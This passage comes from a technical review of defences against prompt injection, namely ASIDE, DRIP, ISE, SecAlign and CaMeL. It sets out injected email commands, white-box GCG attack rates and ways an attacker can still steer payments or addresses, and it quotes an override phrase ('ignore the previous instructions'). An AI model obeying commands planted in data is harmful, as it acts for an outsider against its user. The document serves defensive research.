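The researchers also took 1,000 prompts with a command in the data and gave the command's tokens their unrotated vectors, changing nothing else. The trained ASIDE model then carried out the command almost twice as often. Wording can't explain the difference, because the text was the same. This is stronger evidence than the ISE swap, which applied the wrong vector to the whole data section and not just the injected command.

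### Whether ASIDE escapes the impossibility theorem

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar exempt ASIDE from their theorem. They treat it as an early example of a design with a label that users can't write, that survives every layer and that attention can't modify.

ASIDE meets the first condition but doesn't guarantee the other two, because it rotates vectors only at the model's input. Later layers can preserve the label, weaken it or undo the rotation, and nothing in the design ensures that training will preserve the rotation. The researchers tested whether the layers undid it by comparing the final token's hidden state in ASIDE and ordinary versions of Llama 3.1. The cosine similarity began near 0, reached about 0.8 at layer 8 and fell to about 0.7 by the end, so this model had not undone the rotation. The researchers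 report essentially the same findings for the other models.

More importantly, the rotated email still enters the same attention sum as the user's request. At the first layer, leaving out the usual rescaling of vectors, the email's contribution to the position $c$ where the model chooses an action is

$$\sum_{j \in U} \alpha_{cj}\, W_V R\, e_j$$

where $U$ is the set of untrusted tokens and $R$ is the rotation. The rotation changes this contribution but doesn't remove it. Pant and colleagues use exactly this argument against position markers. They write that even perfect knowledge of source from position would not stop untrusted text from influencing the decision, because the text still reaches it through attention. The same is true of perfect knowledge of source from a rotation.

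ASIDE undermines one premise of the theorem, that models can't perfectly recover the source from shared representations, since the probe recovered it perfectly at the first layer. But this doesn't guarantee that two encodings of the same request always lead to the same decision, which is the property the theorem says is impossible. ASIDE rotates the stranger's request whether he writes it in plain English or in look-alike characters, and the model can still respond differently to the two versions. ASIDE also lacks the other grounds for exemption from the theorem, which are separate encoders, blocked attention or an outside program.

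### Editing tokens and preserving the instruction

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DRIP*, change the network in two places. First, a small added layer edits the starting vector of each data token:

$$e' = e + eW + b$$

where training sets the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$. If $W$ is zero, every data token shifts by the same vector, as in ISE. If $b$ is zero and $W = R - I$, where $R$ is a rotation matrix and $I$ leaves vectors unchanged, the result is $eR$, a rotation as in ASIDE. DRIP's edit can therefore reproduce either method, and training looks for something better.

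For example, suppose the first number in a token's vector measures how much the token resembles part of a command. "Send" is $(3, 1)$ and "Tuesday" is $(0, 2)$. A matrix that sets the first number to zero changes "send" to $(0, 1)$ and leaves "Tuesday" unchanged. Liu and colleagues want an edit like this, which removes a word's force as an instruction but keeps its meaning. But the edit uses only the token's own vector, so it changes "ignore" the same way in "ignore the previous instructions" and "please ignore the noise outside". Later layers have to distinguish the two.

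The second change is a path from the instruction directly to the output. Let $h_{\text{out}}$ be the final hidden state from which the model would normally predict the next token, and $h_{\text{instr}}$ the final hidden state of the last instruction token. DRIP predicts from their average:

$$h' = \tfrac12 h_{\text{out}} + \tfrac12 h_{\text{instr}}$$

The instruction comes before the data, and a token's representation can't depend on later tokens. Nothing in the email can therefore change $h_{\text{instr}}$, so the attacker can influence only the other half.

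DRIP trains on preferred and rejected answers, as SecAlign does, but its preferred answer treats an injected command as content. When the user asks for a paragraph to be rewritten in modern English and it includes a question about London's river, the model rewrites the question instead of answering it. For the email assistant, this is better than ignoring the injected line, because the user can still learn what the stranger asked for. The training data also includes the same commands as genuine instructions, so the model can't succeed by always ignoring certain phrases.

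The table shows results for two models. The first percentage column gives the share of commands that the model followed as instructions instead of treating as data. White-box attacks are GCG strings optimised with full access to the model. Usefulness is the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model | Defence | Correct in both places | White-box attack success | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-8B | None | 21.4% | 98.1% | 85.4% |
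| LLaMA-8B | SecAlign | 31.9% | 66.7% | 64.6% |
| LLaMA-8B | ISE | 18.4% | 98.6% | 16.4% |
| LLaMA-8B | DRIP | 80.9% | 1.1% | 83.9% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 20.0% | 100.0% | 86.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 58.6% | 98.6% | 72.1% |
| Mistral-7B | ISE | 0.0% | 66.8% | 1.6% |
| Mistral-7B | DRIP | 70.7% | 3.4% | 82.8% |

DRIP has by far the best results here, but the comparison favours it. Liu and colleagues built its training data from the training half of the benchmark behind the first column. Their version of ISE also failed to train properly, which is weak evidence against the method because ISE models remained useful in Wu and colleagues' experiments and in the ASIDE comparison. They did not compare DRIP with ASIDE. On InjecAgent, a benchmark for tool-using agents, DRIP reduced attack success on LLaMA-8B from 64.2% to 0.5%, but SecAlign reduced it to zero without changing the architecture.

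Versions of DRIP with one part changed give a better idea of what each part does. These results are all for LLaMA-8B.

| Version | Correct in both places | White-box attack success | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DRIP | 80.9% | 1.1% | 83.9% |
| No path from the instruction | 84.9% | 62.8% | 83.0% |
| One shared vector instead of the token edit | 90.1% | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| No commands that appear both as instruction and as data | 81.0% | 69.9% | 85.0% |
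| No rejected answers | 58.5% | 0.0% | 71.9% |

A single shared vector, much like the one in ISE, separated instructions from data better than DRIP's own edit did, but made the model somewhat less useful. The complexity of the label therefore can't explain DRIP's high score, and DRIP's training probably matters more. Without the path from the instruction, the model still had the label and separated instructions from data well, but white-box attacks succeeded 62.8% of the time. A model can thus score highly on ordinary injections even when a determined attacker can find text that gets past the label.

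### How much the path from the instruction can protect

According to Liu and colleagues, averaging the two states at least doubles the change an attacker must cause to replace the model's next token. The formula supports a weaker claim. Let $m_{\text{out}}$ be the lead of the right token over the attacker's token when the model predicts from $h_{\text{out}}$ alone, and $m_{\text{instr}}$ the corresponding lead for $h_{\text{instr}}$. An injection that lowers the first lead by $\delta$ succeeds when

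$$\tfrac12(m_{\text{out}} - \delta) + \tfrac12 m_{\text{instr}} < 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \delta > m_{\text{out}} + m_{\text{instr}}$$

If both leads are 4, averaging doubles the change the attacker needs, from more than 4 to more than 8. If the instruction favours neither token, $m_{\text{instr}}$ is 0 and a change of more than 4 is still enough, because averaging halves both the attacker's influence and the lead he has to overcome.

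The size of $m_{\text{instr}}$ depends on the attack. An instruction to rewrite a paragraph makes "hacked" an unlikely first word, so the path should help a lot in this test. An instruction to pay a bill doesn't favour the real account number over a false one. The path should therefore protect the model much less against attacks that supply false details for the user's own task, such as those that worked on GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' experiments. DRIP's "hacked" tests don't measure protection against such attacks.

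Liu and colleagues report a milder example of remaining influence. They asked the model for a pun, and the data contained an injected question about what a bed is used for. The model didn't answer the question, but its pun was about sleep.

### From repair to cause

The ASIDE experiments support the structural explanation. Two versions of a model had the same training, but only one had starting vectors that labelled the source of the text. That version obeyed fewer injected commands on average, although nobody had taught it to recognise attacks or judge requests. When an intervention removed the label from a command, the model became more likely to obey it, which also supports the structural explanation.

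But a repair can work without correcting the original fault, as the learned attention gates did. An ordinary model might represent that a line came from an email and still follow it, and a more conspicuous label could make it easier for the model to learn not to follow commands in emails. The ordinary architecture in the ASIDE experiments also had tags and an explanatory prompt, so the comparison doesn't show whether the rotation helped because outsiders couldn't forge it, because every token carried it, or because it was present from the first layer.

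In Llama 3.1 with ASIDE, a simple probe could read the source of every token from the first layer, yet 41.3% of the "hacked" attacks with the command at the end still succeeded. These attacks contain no plausible lie about approval, so most of them probably didn't succeed because the model misjudged their legitimacy. Some of the successes may be harmless mentions of the word "hacked". In the others, the model most likely had information about the source but didn't give it enough weight, which the representational explanation doesn't cover. The training would explain this, because the examples seldom put a command in the data, so the model rarely had to learn what the source label implied for one.

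This reading fits the ISE results, where source vectors did not help a model trained on clean data with text headings, while a model trained on attacks came to depend on them. A model needs both a label and training that rewards using it. Researchers could test this by repeating the role probes of Ye and colleagues on the injections that succeed against ASIDE. If the injected words still register as user text in the later layers, the label has failed to correct the representation. If they register as data, the fault is in how the model uses that information.

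### A plan that the email cannot change

A program outside the model can enforce a label without relying on the model to respect it. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proposed such a system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. *ASIDE* describes CaMeL as complementary to changes inside the model, because it controls the flow of instructions and data at the system level.

CaMeL uses two models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a short program that fulfils it. The second reads untrusted text and extracts information from it, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a security policy before any tool acts on that value.

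When the user asks for a summary of the morning's inbox, the first model writes a program that fetches the emails, has the second model summarise them, and shows the result. It writes the program before either model has read the stranger's email. The line about the salary spreadsheet may completely deceive the second model, but that model can't open files or send mail, and the program has no step that does either. The stranger can still affect the summary. He could make it leave out his request, or make it claim that the finance director wants the spreadsheet sent, in the hope that the user will send it.

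This repair works much like a prepared statement in a database. The program sets the actions in advance, and the emails supply the values they use.

A fixed plan doesn't protect the values that fill its gaps. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the meeting minutes to the address in a colleague's email. The plan now includes sending a file to an address taken from the inbox. If the stranger has written that the colleague's address has changed, the second model may return the stranger's address instead. The interpreter can use the record of sources to detect that the address depends on an outsider's email, and a policy can then block the message or require the user's confirmation.

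To be safe, the record must include every source that might have affected a value. If the second model read the whole inbox to find the address, any email might have affected its answer, so the interpreter has to treat even the correct address as dependent on the stranger's email. The user would then have to confirm a harmless message. A program that opened only the colleague's email would avoid this, provided the mail system had verified the sender.

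CaMeL's protection of the plan falls under the theorem's exception for outside programs that decide which tools a model may use. It doesn't depend on how the second model represents roles, or on whether an attacker has found words that get past that model's training. However, the guarantee depends on how well the policy is written. If the policy lets the assistant pay any supplier on a list, and an attacker gets onto the list, the interpreter will approve a payment to him.

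### Tasks that depend on what an email says

Isolation limits the system little when the user's request determines the steps, but more when the emails do. If the user says "deal with whatever my manager needs this morning", no model can write the full program until something has read the manager's emails. The system could write a new plan after reading them, but then an email would influence the plan, which isolation was meant to prevent. It could also show the user each proposed step, which is safe but leaves the user with much of the work.

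Some of these tasks become possible if someone states the rule in advance. For the travel refund, a program could accept approvals only from the head of department's verified address and pay no more than a fixed limit. But someone has to foresee the kind of request and write down who may approve what.

A label inside the model is more flexible, since the model can act on what it reads in some cases and not in others. But it offers no guarantee, and the usual training may remove the flexibility. *ASIDE* assumes that an email client should always treat the content of emails as data, never as instructions, and the separation score counts every command that a model carries out from the data as an error. An assistant that pays a refund because the head of department's email tells it to would therefore be marked wrong.

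The usefulness scores for ISE, ASIDE and DRIP come mostly from single questions and short tasks in which the user's instruction is complete. They show that a labelled model can still write, answer questions and follow formatting rules, but they don't measure whether it can act on a genuine request in an email. Dhouib and colleagues tried a few tasks of this kind, and their results suggest that the loss of usefulness can be large.
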